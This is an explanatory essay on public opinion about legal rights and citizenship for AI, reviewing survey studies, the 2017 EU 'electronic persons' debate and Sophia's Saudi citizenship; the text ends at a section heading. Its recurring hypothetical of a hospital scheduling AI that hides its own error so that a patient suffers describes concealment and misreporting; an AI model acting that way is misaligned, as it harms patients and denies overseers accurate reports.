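# Public opinion on AI rights after AI misconduct, and whether one harmful act changes views on AI citizenship

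## What AI citizenship means and what a survey answer measures

Research on public opinion about AI rights studies which legal rights, if any, people think artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have. These could include protection from abuse or the power to own property and go to court. The most far-reaching would be citizenship, or membership of a state. A narrower question is whether and how these opinions change when an AI system does something harmful.

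Suppose a woman reads that a hospital's AI scheduling system hid its own error and that a patient suffered as a result. An interviewer then asks her whether AI systems should ever be able to become citizens of her country, and she strongly disagrees. She might have given the same answer the day before, or she may be expressing anger at this system or the hospital. No known experiment has measured support for AI citizenship before and after a harmful act. The available evidence comes from studies of related questions, which are easy to misread without knowing what respondents take "citizens" to mean and what an answer on a five-point scale can measure.

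### Concern, rights, personhood and citizenship

Moral concern is the least that a survey respondent could be refusing. It is the view that how people treat an AI matters for the AI's own sake, and it needs no law. A legal right is a single entitlement that a court will enforce, such as the right to hold property. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights or duties. AI citizenship would make an AI system a member of a state. Survey researchers usually describe it as a right to a nationality, which Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) define in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* as a legal tie between a state and an individual. The tie gives the state some jurisdiction over the individual, who gains rights, such as the vote, and takes on duties.

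Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. A company is a legal person that can sue, be sued and sign contracts, though people don't think it has feelings. Its other rights depend on the country. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, points out that most companies in the European Union, unlike American ones, have no privacy rights of their own and no political rights such as freedom of speech. New Zealand even made the Whanganui River a legal person, although humans have to act for it. Rights also vary among humans, since children are persons and citizens but cannot vote.

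"Legal personhood for AI" could mean only that a system has an account in its own name from which people it harms can collect damages. Someone could accept that and still find AI citizenship absurd.

Ordinary people distinguish between legal protection and personhood when surveys ask about each one. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 1,061 American adults, had separate questions on how far the law should protect various groups, whether any of their members are "persons", and whether they should have standing, meaning the right to bring a lawsuit. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the desired level of protection for corporations at 48, the lowest of nine groups, and for animals at 73. Yet 54% considered at least some corporations persons, compared with 48% for animals.

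### How the question became public in 2017

AI personhood and robot citizenship reached the newspapers in the same year, for largely unrelated reasons. The personhood story began with a report on legal rules for robots drafted by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons’* reported that it passed the legal affairs committee easily. The full chamber adopted the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February 2017. The text is a request to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, and did not itself change anyone's legal status.

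The proposal addresses who should pay when a robot causes harm. Under the law at the time, a robot could not be liable. A victim had to find a human (the maker, owner or user) who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, or rely on strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. Members of the Parliament feared that if robots could learn and make their own decisions, some victims would have nobody to claim from. They asked the Commission to consider six remedies. Five involve insurance, compensation funds or a register that links each robot to its fund. The sixth, meant for the long run, is a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

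The adopted sentence is much weaker than the headlines implied. The draft referred to "specific rights and obligations", but the adopted sentence drops the rights and names only one duty, to pay. Another paragraph places responsibility on humans for now. The liability part of the annex, which lists what the eventual law should contain, includes the insurance and the fund but not electronic persons.

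Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, reported on a letter in which 156 experts from 14 countries warned the Commission against even this idea. One objection, which Pagallo recounts, is that the people behind a robot could use its legal status to avoid liability, leaving victims with nothing once the robot's funds ran out. Pagallo thinks this objection and the Parliament's wording both mix up making a robot answerable in contracts and business with giving it rights of its own. Slaves under Roman law could answer for business dealings to some degree without being legal persons. Pagallo would try out forms of accountability, such as registries and dedicated funds, and set aside full personhood for the foreseeable future.

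All of this grew out of the prospect of robots doing damage, which complicates any survey taken after an incident. The woman who read about the hospital might favor legal status for AI more because she wants something to sue, or turn against it because she suspects the software firm would use that status to avoid liability. In both cases, she could be thinking only about the victim.

Sophia, a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics designed to look like Audrey Hepburn, received Saudi citizenship for reasons unrelated to liability. The CNBC presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin awarded the citizenship on stage at an investment conference in Riyadh on 25 October 2017, as The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017) described, and the robot delivered a line of thanks.

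Sophia's Saudi citizenship had few identifiable legal effects. The Saudi information ministry confirmed the citizenship but did not tell DW what benefits came with it (*Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship*). The World put a similar question to Hanson Robotics and had no reply by the time it published. Two weeks after the event, Katznelson (2017), in *AI Citizen Sophia and Legal Status*, still could not find any details and noted suspicions of a publicity stunt. According to a summary of a report in the Lebanese newspaper Al Diyar (2017), an adviser to the royal court called the nationality and passport a symbolic gesture to present Neom, the kingdom's planned $500 billion city.

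The grant also fits poorly with the kingdom's nationality rules. Saudi nationality normally passes from a Saudi father, and foreigners officially need more than ten years of residence and fluent Arabic to obtain it. The law article *Legal Status of Artificial Intelligence Across Countries* describes the grant as contrary to several Saudi laws. Pagallo finds it less surprising because states have always had wide discretion over whom they admit, and he cites Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator. He adds that courts may one day overturn such decisions for lacking any rational basis. The grant is probably best described as a symbolic one that the government stood by, with no publicly stated rights or duties.

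Makery's *The first robot citizen is a citizen of… Saudi Arabia* (2017), citing the BBC, reported that people tweeted an Arabic hashtag about the robot's nationality nearly 30,000 times within a day. A sarcastic hashtag followed, in which Sophia called for an end to male guardianship. A Saudi woman with a Lebanese partner told Reuters that it hurt to see a robot get the citizenship the state denied her four-year-old. Sophia had done nothing wrong, but critics were angry that people were still waiting for citizenship and other rights. Answers to a survey question on AI citizenship can reflect the same kind of grievance.

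Lima and colleagues included a right to a nationality among the eleven rights in their survey. They say they were inspired by the Saudi citizenship, which was announced at a stage event and which they call "honorary".

### Blaming an AI and caring how it is treated

Psychologists and philosophers distinguish moral agency from moral patiency. In surveys, moral agency means the perceived ability to act rightly or wrongly, and so to deserve praise or blame. Moral patiency is the perceived standing of a being whose treatment matters for its own sake. People see most adults as having both, and a newborn baby as having patiency but almost no agency. They strongly blame an oil company that spills its cargo, but they don't consider whether a fine makes the company suffer.

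The hospital story is about agency, or whether the system knew what it was doing. It contains no information about patiency, such as whether the system can suffer, so a reader can blame the AI harshly without having learned anything about that. Her views of its agency and patiency may still change together, because both depend on mind perception, which is how far people believe that something can think, intend and feel. A machine that hides its mistakes seems to have intentions, and a reader who believes it has them might go on to believe it has feelings too, or might equally see it as scheming without feeling anything.

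Agreeing with some survey items doesn't necessarily mean that a respondent wants to benefit the AI. Lima and colleagues asked about a right "to sue and be sued", and a respondent who is furious with an AI has good reason to want it to be sued. Support for protecting AI from cruelty is similarly ambiguous. Kate Darling, a robot researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told The World that laws against violence to lifelike robots might make sense if such violence desensitises the people who commit it. Someone who agrees with her wants to protect humans, but will give the same answer as someone who thinks that the robot itself matters.

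### What an answer on a scale records

A stated stance is the answer a person gives to a survey question about AI rights, personhood or citizenship. In the study by Lima and colleagues, people read statements such as "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work" and chose one of five replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers scored the replies from −2 to 2, so someone who ticks "somewhat disagree" has a stated stance of −1. That person faces no consequences for the answer and may never have considered the matter before.

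What a survey answer measures depends on the wording of the question. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* asked respondents to assume an AI that can feel pleasure and pain. Someone who reads the hospital story may see no link between that imagined AI and the scheduling software, so her answer might not change even if she resents the software. The word "person" also makes answers hard to compare. Roughly a third of the public in that survey counted at least some sentient AIs as persons, while just over 6% of the more than 500 law professors in a separate survey did so for "artificially intelligent beings". The paper's preferred explanation is that lawyers and laypeople understand "person" differently.

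Researchers can test whether a harmful act changes stances with a vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a short story and then answer the same questions. For example, 300 people might read about the hospital system hiding its error while another 300 read about the same system working without incident. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the story. The weakness of this method is that the story is short and invented, and people answer within minutes of reading it.

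A before-and-after poll uses real events. For example, a pollster might survey one sample in June and a fresh sample in August, after an AI system does something terrible in July. By August, people have had weeks to absorb the news, but job losses, elections and new products may also have changed their views, and the pollster can't separate those effects from the effect of the incident. Lima and colleagues combined a before-and-after design with an experiment by asking the same people twice and randomly assigning each to read one of four texts in between. This allows a sound comparison between the texts, but it gives weaker evidence on the size of the overall shift because no group answered twice without reading a text.

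Poll results also vary by chance. Sampling error is the difference between a sample's result and the whole population's that arises because researchers asked only some people. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, 33.4% of respondents accepted or leaned towards personhood for some sentient AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 30.7% to 36.2%, or a little under three points either way. The margin is larger when comparing two polls of that size, because both have sampling error, and chance alone can easily put four points between them. A fall from 33% to 30% after an incident would therefore not show that opinion had changed.

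Studies use different scales, but their results can be compared using a standardised effect, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Lima and colleagues found that average support across eleven questions rose by 0.408 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, in the group that read about companies, rivers and other non-humans with rights. The standardised effect, calculated as Hedges' g, was 0.440. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score after reading the text was higher than about 67% of the scores before it. Support for a right to enter contracts rose by more, 0.582 points, but g was almost the same at 0.442 because answers to a single question vary more than averages over eleven.

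Neither statistic can detect growing opposition among people who already chose the lowest answer. On a scale that stops at −2, someone who strongly disagrees at the start can't give a lower answer later, which researchers call a floor effect. The woman in the example may be far more hostile to AI citizens after the hospital story than before it, but she would still tick the same box.

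## What people say about AI rights when no incident is mentioned

Most American voters reject legal rights for AI even without first hearing about an AI doing harm. In a poll of registered voters on 1–4 June 2026, 77% said that AI should always be a tool under human control, 11% said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were not sure. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for The Center Square, an American news service, which reported the results in *Poll* (2026).

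The article presents a choice between two positions. The first is that AI "should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans", and the second is that it should "eventually be eligible for legal rights and personhood". Another sentence in the article uses "or" instead of "and", which could matter to someone who would accept one but not the other. The first position also combines human control with a refusal of rights, so a voter who wants humans in charge but also wants a law against cruelty to AI has no option that fits, and would probably choose the first.

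Support for eventual AI rights or personhood barely differed by party, at 11% among Democrats, 11% among Republicans and 12% among independents who lean towards neither party. Voters are less united on AI regulation. The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 45% thought there was too little, 23% about the right amount and 13% too much. Support for rights varied more by age than by party, and was 21% among people aged 18 to 29. It was 24% among Black respondents, though 62% of them still chose the tool option. Both groups are much smaller than the full sample, so their figures are less certain.

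Support is at 11%, so an incident could lower it by at most 11 points. The poll is large enough to detect a much smaller drop. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error around 11% is a little over one point, so a fall to 9% in a second poll would probably exceed chance, though weighting widens the margin somewhat in real polls. The share choosing the "tool" answer, now 77%, might be more informative after an incident, because unsure voters could move to that answer without changing the level of support.

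### Questions that suppose a sentient AI

Support is more than three times as high in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, began in 2021. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, and 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect.

The Sentience Institute calculates these percentages by counting "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" together and excluding anyone who answered "no opinion". If 100 of 1,000 people had no opinion and 342 agreed, the result would be 38%, although only 34% of the whole sample agreed. The Center Square's figures include unsure voters, but excluding them would raise support only from 11% to 12.5%, so this difference in method explains very little of the gap between the two surveys.

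Supporters of legal rights in the AIMS survey weren't necessarily asking for equality. In the 2021 wave, 37% backed legal rights for sentient AIs and 80% said AIs should be subservient to humans (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 2022). Those shares total 117%, so many respondents must have held both views. They may have had in mind something like animal protection law, which restricts what owners can do without freeing the animals.

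*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. Someone can support a ban and still want rights for any sentient AI that exists despite it, just as someone can oppose breeding dogs with painful deformities and still want the law to protect the ones already born. Some people may favor a ban because they worry about AI suffering, and others because they fear for their own safety. The percentage combines both motives, so a rise after an incident would not show which worry had grown.

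The survey continued in 2025. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a new wave and a supplement but gives no results from either. The Center Square's poll is therefore the more recent measure of opinion on legal rights, and the AIMS figure of 38% is three years old.

### How the same public can give 11% and 38%

Respondents to the two surveys were answering different questions. AIMS respondents had to imagine an AI that can feel, while voters in the June 2026 poll read about "advanced AI systems" and could picture a chatbot that feels nothing. Someone who thinks that only beings with feelings should have rights could support AI rights in the first survey and reject them in the second without changing her mind.

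Few people seem to think of AI as able to feel unless something prompts them to. In a British poll by the research firm Public First, 5% believed that the most advanced AIs can feel pain, while 70% believed it of a goldfish. In the same poll, 62% said an AI would need emotions before they considered it conscious, and 52% said it would need the ability to feel pain. Americans are less dismissive of AI sentience in general. In the 2024 wave of the AIMS survey, 17% thought that sentient AIs already existed, 45% thought they did not and 38% were unsure.

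A rough calculation shows that the same set of opinions could produce both numbers. In the same wave, 35% said that sentient AIs were possible. Suppose that only they think of a feeling machine when a pollster mentions advanced AI, and that 38% of them would give it rights. Overall support would then be about 13%, close to what The Center Square found. The close match may be luck, because the calculation mixes different years and assumes that people who believe in AI sentience are no more likely than everyone else to support rights.

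Sentience probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The AIMS respondents rated their agreement with individual statements, while the voters had to choose rights over human control, which is harder to endorse. AIMS also surveyed adults rather than registered voters, and AI changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Nobody has published a test that asks the same people both questions in the same week, so it is unknown how much of the gap each difference explains.

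The wording of a survey question can make it hard to measure the effect of a harmful act. Questions about existing or advanced systems concern the kind of AI people see in the news, but support for rights is already near the bottom of the scale, so it can't fall much further. Questions about sentient AI leave much more room for support to fall, but respondents may not connect them with real products. A study that used only one type of question could easily find no change and wrongly conclude that the act had no effect.

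### Protection, lawsuits and the vote

Support also depends on the right in question. In the 2021 survey *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter found that, on average, people wanted the law to protect sentient AI at a level of 50 out of 100, compared with 94 for humans living in the country and 85 for the environment. Respondents thought the law currently protected sentient AI at about 24, so on average they wanted roughly twice as much protection as they believed it had.

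An average of 50 could come from everyone choosing the middle of the scale, or from half the sample choosing 0 and half choosing 100, so it doesn't necessarily mean 50% support. The questions on legal status are easier to interpret. About 35% accepted or leaned towards giving sentient AI "the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases", and 33% counted some sentient AIs as persons. Sentient AI had the lowest result of the nine groups on both questions. For people who will live more than a century from now, support for the right to bring a lawsuit was 41%.

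Martínez and Winter's 33% and the AIMS survey's 38% may be closer than they look, because Martínez and Winter kept answers such as "it depends" and "insufficient knowledge" in the total, whereas the AIMS researchers drop "no opinion". Both surveys asked about sentient AI, and together they suggest that about a third of Americans in the early 2020s would have given such an AI some legal status.

Politics had a modest influence in 2021. Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to call some sentient AIs persons, though the researchers found no reliable difference on lawsuits. The regression result for personhood implies that a strongly liberal respondent's odds of saying yes were about 1.8 times those of a strongly conservative one. The Center Square's poll five years later found no gap between the parties. The political difference may have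 disappeared, but it is also possible that liberals respond more to the word "sentient", or that support is too low in every party for a gap to show.

The highest support for anything called a robot right comes from *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022), which surveyed 439 people in the United States, the European Union and Asia in 2020 and 2021. The researchers adapted twenty rights from human rights treaties, a draft declaration on animals, company law and work on robots. The right to food became access to energy, the right to health became updates and maintenance, and killing, in the animal declaration, became terminating a robot indefinitely. Respondents rated each right on a seven-point scale from opposition to support.

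The answers fell into two groups. The first contained six rights connected with keeping a robot working, and about 80% of people agreed that robots should get updates and energy, process the data they collect and be free from abuse. People were less willing to grant the thirteen social and political rights in the second group, which included voting, standing for election, owning property, earning fair wages and crossing borders.

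De Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have read the first group as operating requirements. A phone also needs power and updates, but people don't generally think it has a right to them. They suggest that even the item on abuse may have made respondents think of damage to somebody else's property. The 80% is therefore poor evidence of concern for robots and almost no evidence of views on AI citizenship, which is much closer to the rights in the second group.

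Their study gives some evidence about what could change support for the second group. They sorted respondents into three types by their opinions. In the largest type, with 245 people, willingness to grant social and political rights rose with the belief that robots would eventually have feelings. This belief alone accounted for 19% of the variation, and no other belief or reason improved the prediction enough to be kept. In the most sceptical type, with 93 people, beliefs about robots' ability to think were among the predictors. These are correlations, and people who already like the idea of robot rights may be more willing to imagine robots with feelings. But if the links are causal, an incident that makes an AI look clever and deceitful could affect these two types of people differently.

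*Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) reports how American adults responded in 2021 and 2023 to the same three statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Most people disagreed that an AGI should have the same rights as a human being, and they disagreed more strongly in 2023. Over the same two years, agreement that AGI was possible grew, while agreement that anyone should build it weakened.

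Over the same two years, moral concern for AI rose in the AIMS survey. People can care more about how humans treat an AI while becoming more opposed to making it their equal. Support for legal rights in the survey barely moved, from 37% to 38%. The period included the release of ChatGPT and much other AI news, but no single harmful act that would explain the changes, so opinion on AI rights evidently shifts without one.

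### Who answers the survey

Many of the experiments in this field recruit through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Martínez and Winter used its "representative sample" option, which matches the sample to the population on a few characteristics. Pauketat and colleagues tested how well that option works by running the 2024 AIMS survey twice, in November and December. They recruited 1,099 American adults through the polling company Ipsos and other panels, balancing the sample on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They recruited another 1,510 through Prolific's representative option.

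The two samples gave significantly different answers on 82% of the questions. The table shows some of the differences that Pauketat and colleagues reported. For the three averages at the bottom, a higher number means more of the quality named.

| Measure | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
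| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have no religion, or are agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Mind perception | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 |

Prolific respondents had more experience with AI, worried less about it, and showed less moral concern for it. The lower moral concern is a little surprising because the Prolific sample was also more liberal, and liberals were more generous toward AI in Martínez and Winter's study.

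Reweighting the Prolific answers would not solve the problem, because people who sign up for Prolific differ from everyone else in some way that the survey didn't measure. Pauketat and colleagues used a standard method to divide the gap between the two samples' averages into a part explained by measured differences, such as age, income and exposure to AI, and a part that those differences can't explain. Measured differences explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern. Based on those differences, the Prolific sample should have seen more mind in AI than the Ipsos sample did, but it saw less.

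Comparing results from different survey providers could make an AI accident seem to have changed public opinion when it hadn't. If one team measured support for the ban with Ipsos in June, and another measured it on Prolific in August after a well-publicised AI accident, support would appear to fall from 66% to 57% even if nobody had changed their mind. A newspaper might then report that the accident had made people more relaxed about sentient AI.

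Experiments are safer, because random assignment compares Prolific users with other Prolific users, but the size of a change might still differ in the country as a whole. Prolific users start with less moral concern, so it has less room to fall, but they also see less threat and so could become more alarmed. A story about a chatbot that lies may affect someone who talks to chatbots every week less. These are guesses, and the 2024 comparison can't test them because it measured attitudes without trying to change them. Pauketat and colleagues similarly warn that an advocacy message that persuades a Prolific sample may be less persuasive to the general population.

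The comparison also casts some doubt on the finding that a third of Americans would call some sentient AIs persons. If Prolific users differed from the public in 2021 as they did in 2024, the true share was probably higher. It is unclear how much higher, because the AIMS comparison covers other questions.

### Other countries, and citizenship by name

Evidence from outside the United States is limited but points in much the same direction. In Public First's British poll, 30% said that an AI should be treated equally if it could feel on the same level as a human, and 25% would give a human-level AGI the right to refuse a task it didn't want to do. Martínez and Winter cite older research on Japan, China and Thailand in which only a minority favored any legal rights for robots.

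De Graaf and colleagues found Americans the most willing to grant robots rights, Europeans the least, and people from Asia in between. They call a cultural explanation premature, with good reason. The regional samples differed in age and education, and the European one had only 97 people. The Americans and Europeans were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, and the Asian participants through Prolific. Given the AIMS comparison, the choice of website may explain part of the difference.

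These surveys rarely ask about citizenship directly. De Graaf and colleagues asked about voting, running for office and other things citizens can usually do, each as a separate right. The closest known question to AI citizenship comes from Lima and colleagues, who asked about a right to a nationality. Their online respondents mostly opposed AI and robot rights.

Support for giving citizenship to existing or advanced AI systems is probably no higher than the 11% who would consider rights or personhood, since people who think AI should always be a tool are unlikely to want it as a citizen with a vote. This is an inference, and it depends on what respondents imagine citizenship to involve. Someone who remembers Sophia might think of a stage ceremony and a symbolic passport, and see no harm in agreeing.

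## How a short text or a change of wording moves those answers

People's answers about AI rights can change within minutes. Lima and colleagues recruited 1,270 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a survey called "What Do You Think About Robots and AI?" and questioned them before and after they read a short set of illustrated cards. People spent an average of 98 seconds on the cards, and half of them finished the whole survey in under six minutes.

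Before reading anything, respondents on average opposed ten of the eleven rights and supported only protection from cruel treatment and punishment. The table shows the averages for all 1,270 people, on the scale from −2 to 2.

| Right | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruelty | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
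| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Opposition to all ten rights weakened, but people still opposed each one on average. Copyright came closest to support, with an average score of −0.03 among people who read the most persuasive cards.

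### What the four texts changed

The cards about companies, rivers and other non-humans with rights raised support the most, with a standardised effect of 0.44. The effect was 0.28 for people who read a plain explanation that the law does not reserve personhood for humans. It was only 0.14 for those who read that scholars disagree about what an entity needs to qualify as a legal person, and 0.13 for those who read that the law has at some time refused women, slaves and children rights that other humans had.

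The weak effect of the human examples is a little surprising, because the history of slavery seems a stronger moral argument than company law. Lima and colleagues suggest that readers didn't connect the past treatment of humans with machines. Companies may also be an easier precedent to accept, since a reader can agree that a company has rights without believing it has a mind.

Of the people who opposed AI rights at the start, 16.6% supported them afterwards. This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it sounds, because the researchers counted people as opponents if their average over the eleven answers was below zero and as supporters if it was above. Someone who started just below zero could change sides by moving two answers up one step each. The paper doesn't report how many people crossed in the other direction, so some of the 16.6% may have crossed zero without being persuaded.

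### The right to a nationality

Nationality was about as unpopular as payment for work. The average rose by 0.294 points after people read the text, a standardised effect of 0.22. This is equivalent to 29 in every 100 people moving up one step, for example from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", while the rest did not change. The new average of −0.51 was still about halfway between "somewhat disagree" and the neutral answer.

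Lima and colleagues give numbers for the nationality result only for the four groups combined and show the separate groups in charts, but their figures for other rights limit how large the effect on nationality could have been in each group. Among people who read about non-human rights holders, answers changed most on contracts, lawsuits and assets. The smallest of those three effects was 0.42, so the effect on nationality in that group must have been smaller. The effect on nationality was at most 0.26 among people who read the plain explanation of personhood, and probably no more than 0.19 among those who read the cards on scholarly disagreement. The non-human examples had the largest effect fairly consistently across the rights, so they probably had the largest effect on nationality too.

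The average for nationality, −0.81, also has more room to fall than the 11% support in The Center Square's poll. It could fall by another 1.2 points, because many of the people who opposed nationality had not chosen the lowest answer.

### What the wording changed

Lima and colleagues wrote every statement in three styles and picked one at random each time a statement appeared. The explicit style used the word "right", as in "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work". The direct style dropped that word, as in "Robots should receive payment for their work". The indirect style made the machine the object of the sentence or left it in the background, as in "Valid contracts can have robots as parties".

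A pollster could shift support for AI contract rights as much by rewording the question as by showing people the most persuasive of the four texts. Before anyone had read the cards, support was at least 0.46 standardised units higher with the indirect wording than with either alternative. The most persuasive text, which gave non-human examples, raised support by 0.44.

The word "right" also made people less willing to protect machines from cruelty, by at least 0.39. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that respondents who saw that word opposed even this protection, averaging about −0.2, so the net support in the table comes from people who saw the other two wordings. Lima and colleagues infer that people think cruelty to machines is wrong but don't want to give machines a right against it. They suspect that indirect wording sounds like a new duty for humans instead of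 a new entitlement for a machine.

The effect of wording depended on the right. People favored copyright and payment more when the statement used the word "right". For the right to life, the indirect version, "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots", was the least popular, perhaps because it sounds like a ban on off switches.

Answers about nationality seem to have been less sensitive to wording. The explicit version, "Robots should have the right to a nationality", again had the lowest support, but it was only 0.065 below the next lowest. With around 420 people seeing each version, chance could easily produce that gap. People may recognise nationality as a right whether or not the statement says so, because it is such a specific legal status.

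Half the study's conditions described the machines as "fully autonomous", which raised support by 0.10 before the cards and 0.17 after them. News about an AI that does damage on its own initiative also emphasises its autonomy. This could offset a little of the anger if it has the same effect there, but nobody in this study was reading about harm.

### How much of the change was persuasion

Participants in a study can often guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who rejects ten rights, reads some cards about how flexible the law is, and then sees the same rights again may well guess that the researchers hope for a different answer. Lima and colleagues concede that most of the texts were "somewhat one-sided" in favor of rights, and no group answered twice without reading one.

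The researchers still consider this bias minimal, for two reasons. People spent over a minute and a half on the cards, which suggests that they took in the content. The answers also moved consistently upwards, whereas the researchers would expect them to move in different directions if participants were merely reacting to being asked again. The second reason is weak, because people who guess that the researchers favor AI rights would raise nearly all their answers, which is what the study found.

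The differences between the groups are better evidence of persuasion. Everyone read something sympathetic and answered twice, but average support rose by 0.41 points after the non-human examples and by only 0.13 after the human ones. If repetition and a wish to please the researchers produced the whole 0.13, and affected both groups equally, the non-human examples would still account for 0.28 points. This is probably the safest estimate in the study, although the cards about companies with rights may also have hinted more obviously at the answer the researchers wanted.

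Average support for protection from cruelty rose by only 0.04. This is slight evidence that people were not only trying to please the researchers, since they could have raised this answer along with the others. Lima and colleagues attribute the small rise to a lack of room for improvement, but an average of 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2 leaves plenty of room. A more likely explanation is that the cards dealt with legal status and gave people no new reason to care about cruelty.

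The researchers repeated the experiment with 164 Americans whom the survey company Qualtrics selected to match the country on age, gender and region. The two samples ranked the eleven rights similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 before participants saw the cards and 0.66 after. However, the cards looked different on the second platform and the researchers chose not to compare levels of support, so the repeat is weak evidence on whether the texts would change the general public's support by the same amount.

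The study did not survey participants again later, so it can't show whether any change in their views lasted. It also didn't test a text against AI rights, which Lima and colleagues recommend for future work, so it can't show whether support falls as readily as it rises.

### Two explanations for unstable answers

People can give different answers to the same question at different times, even when nobody has tried to persuade them. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin. That result would occur if only about 30% of people had firm views and the rest flipped a coin.

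Converse used the third interview to check whether people were slowly changing their minds. If they were, their second set of answers should have predicted their third better than their first set did, because less time had passed. The two sets predicted it equally well. He concluded that a core of people had fixed opinions and that the rest had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity. It fitted other questions slightly less well, so Converse allowed for a small group who had really changed sides.

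Vague questions could also produce unstable answers, but Converse found that people who had raised a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers about it. He called the people with real opinions on a subject its "issue public". For housing and electricity, this group was less than 20% of the electorate. The issue public for AI citizenship could easily be smaller, since most people have even less reason to think about it.

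Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that people usually give unstable answers because they hold conflicting opinions. Most people have reasons for and against a policy, which Zaller and Feldman call considerations. When an interviewer asks a question, a few of these come to mind, especially any the person has thought about recently, and the answer is roughly their average. One teacher in their data could have believed all along both that schools were in crisis and that government was too big, but gave the first as a reason for more government spending in May and the second as a reason for cuts in June.

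Zaller and Feldman tested this by asking people in two interviews, a month apart, what had gone through their minds as they answered. Among people whose comments all pointed the same way, about 90% gave the same answer both times. Among the few whose comments were evenly split, 50% to 60% did. The order of questions can have a similar effect. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. Zaller and Feldman also predicted that making people stop and think before answering would bring more considerations to mind and make their answers steadier over time, but it didn't.

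The results on AI rights fit Zaller and Feldman's account better than the idea that people answer at random. Someone who has just learned that a river is a legal person has a new reason to say yes, though they may forget it within days. Random answers should average out around the middle of the scale, so they can't explain why ten averages moved in the same direction after people read the cards. They also can't explain the average for nationality before people read the cards, which was −0.81. Even if everyone with a firm opinion had strongly disagreed, those people would have had to make up at least 40% of the sample to bring the average down that far.

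### What each explanation predicts after a harmful act

If Converse is right, news of an AI doing harm should barely change average support for AI citizenship. People with no opinion would continue to answer at random, and most people with firm opinions would keep them. Only a few people who follow the subject would really change their minds, and that change should last.

Converse allows that some news reaches almost everyone. In 1960, even the least informed voters learned that the Democratic presidential candidate was Catholic, and it affected how they voted. The fact was simple and its connection to the election was obvious. "An AI hid its error and a patient suffered" is just as simple, but readers have to work out for themselves what it has to do with citizenship. Converse's argument implies that many people wouldn't make the connection unless a politician or journalist made it for them.

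Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts a larger change that fades. Right after the incident, the harm would be one of the first things to come to mind, so people with mixed feelings would answer more negatively. Those who already had only reasons to object would answer as before. Support should recover as people think about the incident less, unless it leaves them with a lasting reason to object. The direction of the change is uncertain, since people who want to be able to sue an AI might become more supportive of legal personhood.

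A pollster could distinguish the two theories by asking the same people about AI citizenship before an incident, a week after it and six months later. A drop in support that disappears by the third interview would favor Zaller and Feldman. If the average hardly moves while many people switch sides in both directions, that would favor Converse. The pollster would need to ask about citizenship before mentioning the incident, because under Zaller and Feldman's theory a reminder in the questionnaire could cause the drop by itself.

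## How people judge an AI that has done harm

A harmful act could make an AI seem more like a person, because the AI appears to have intentions, or less like one, because it appears to lack the qualities that make people human. Either reaction could affect support for AI rights, which tends to be higher among people who believe machines could have feelings.

### Two theories about wrongdoers

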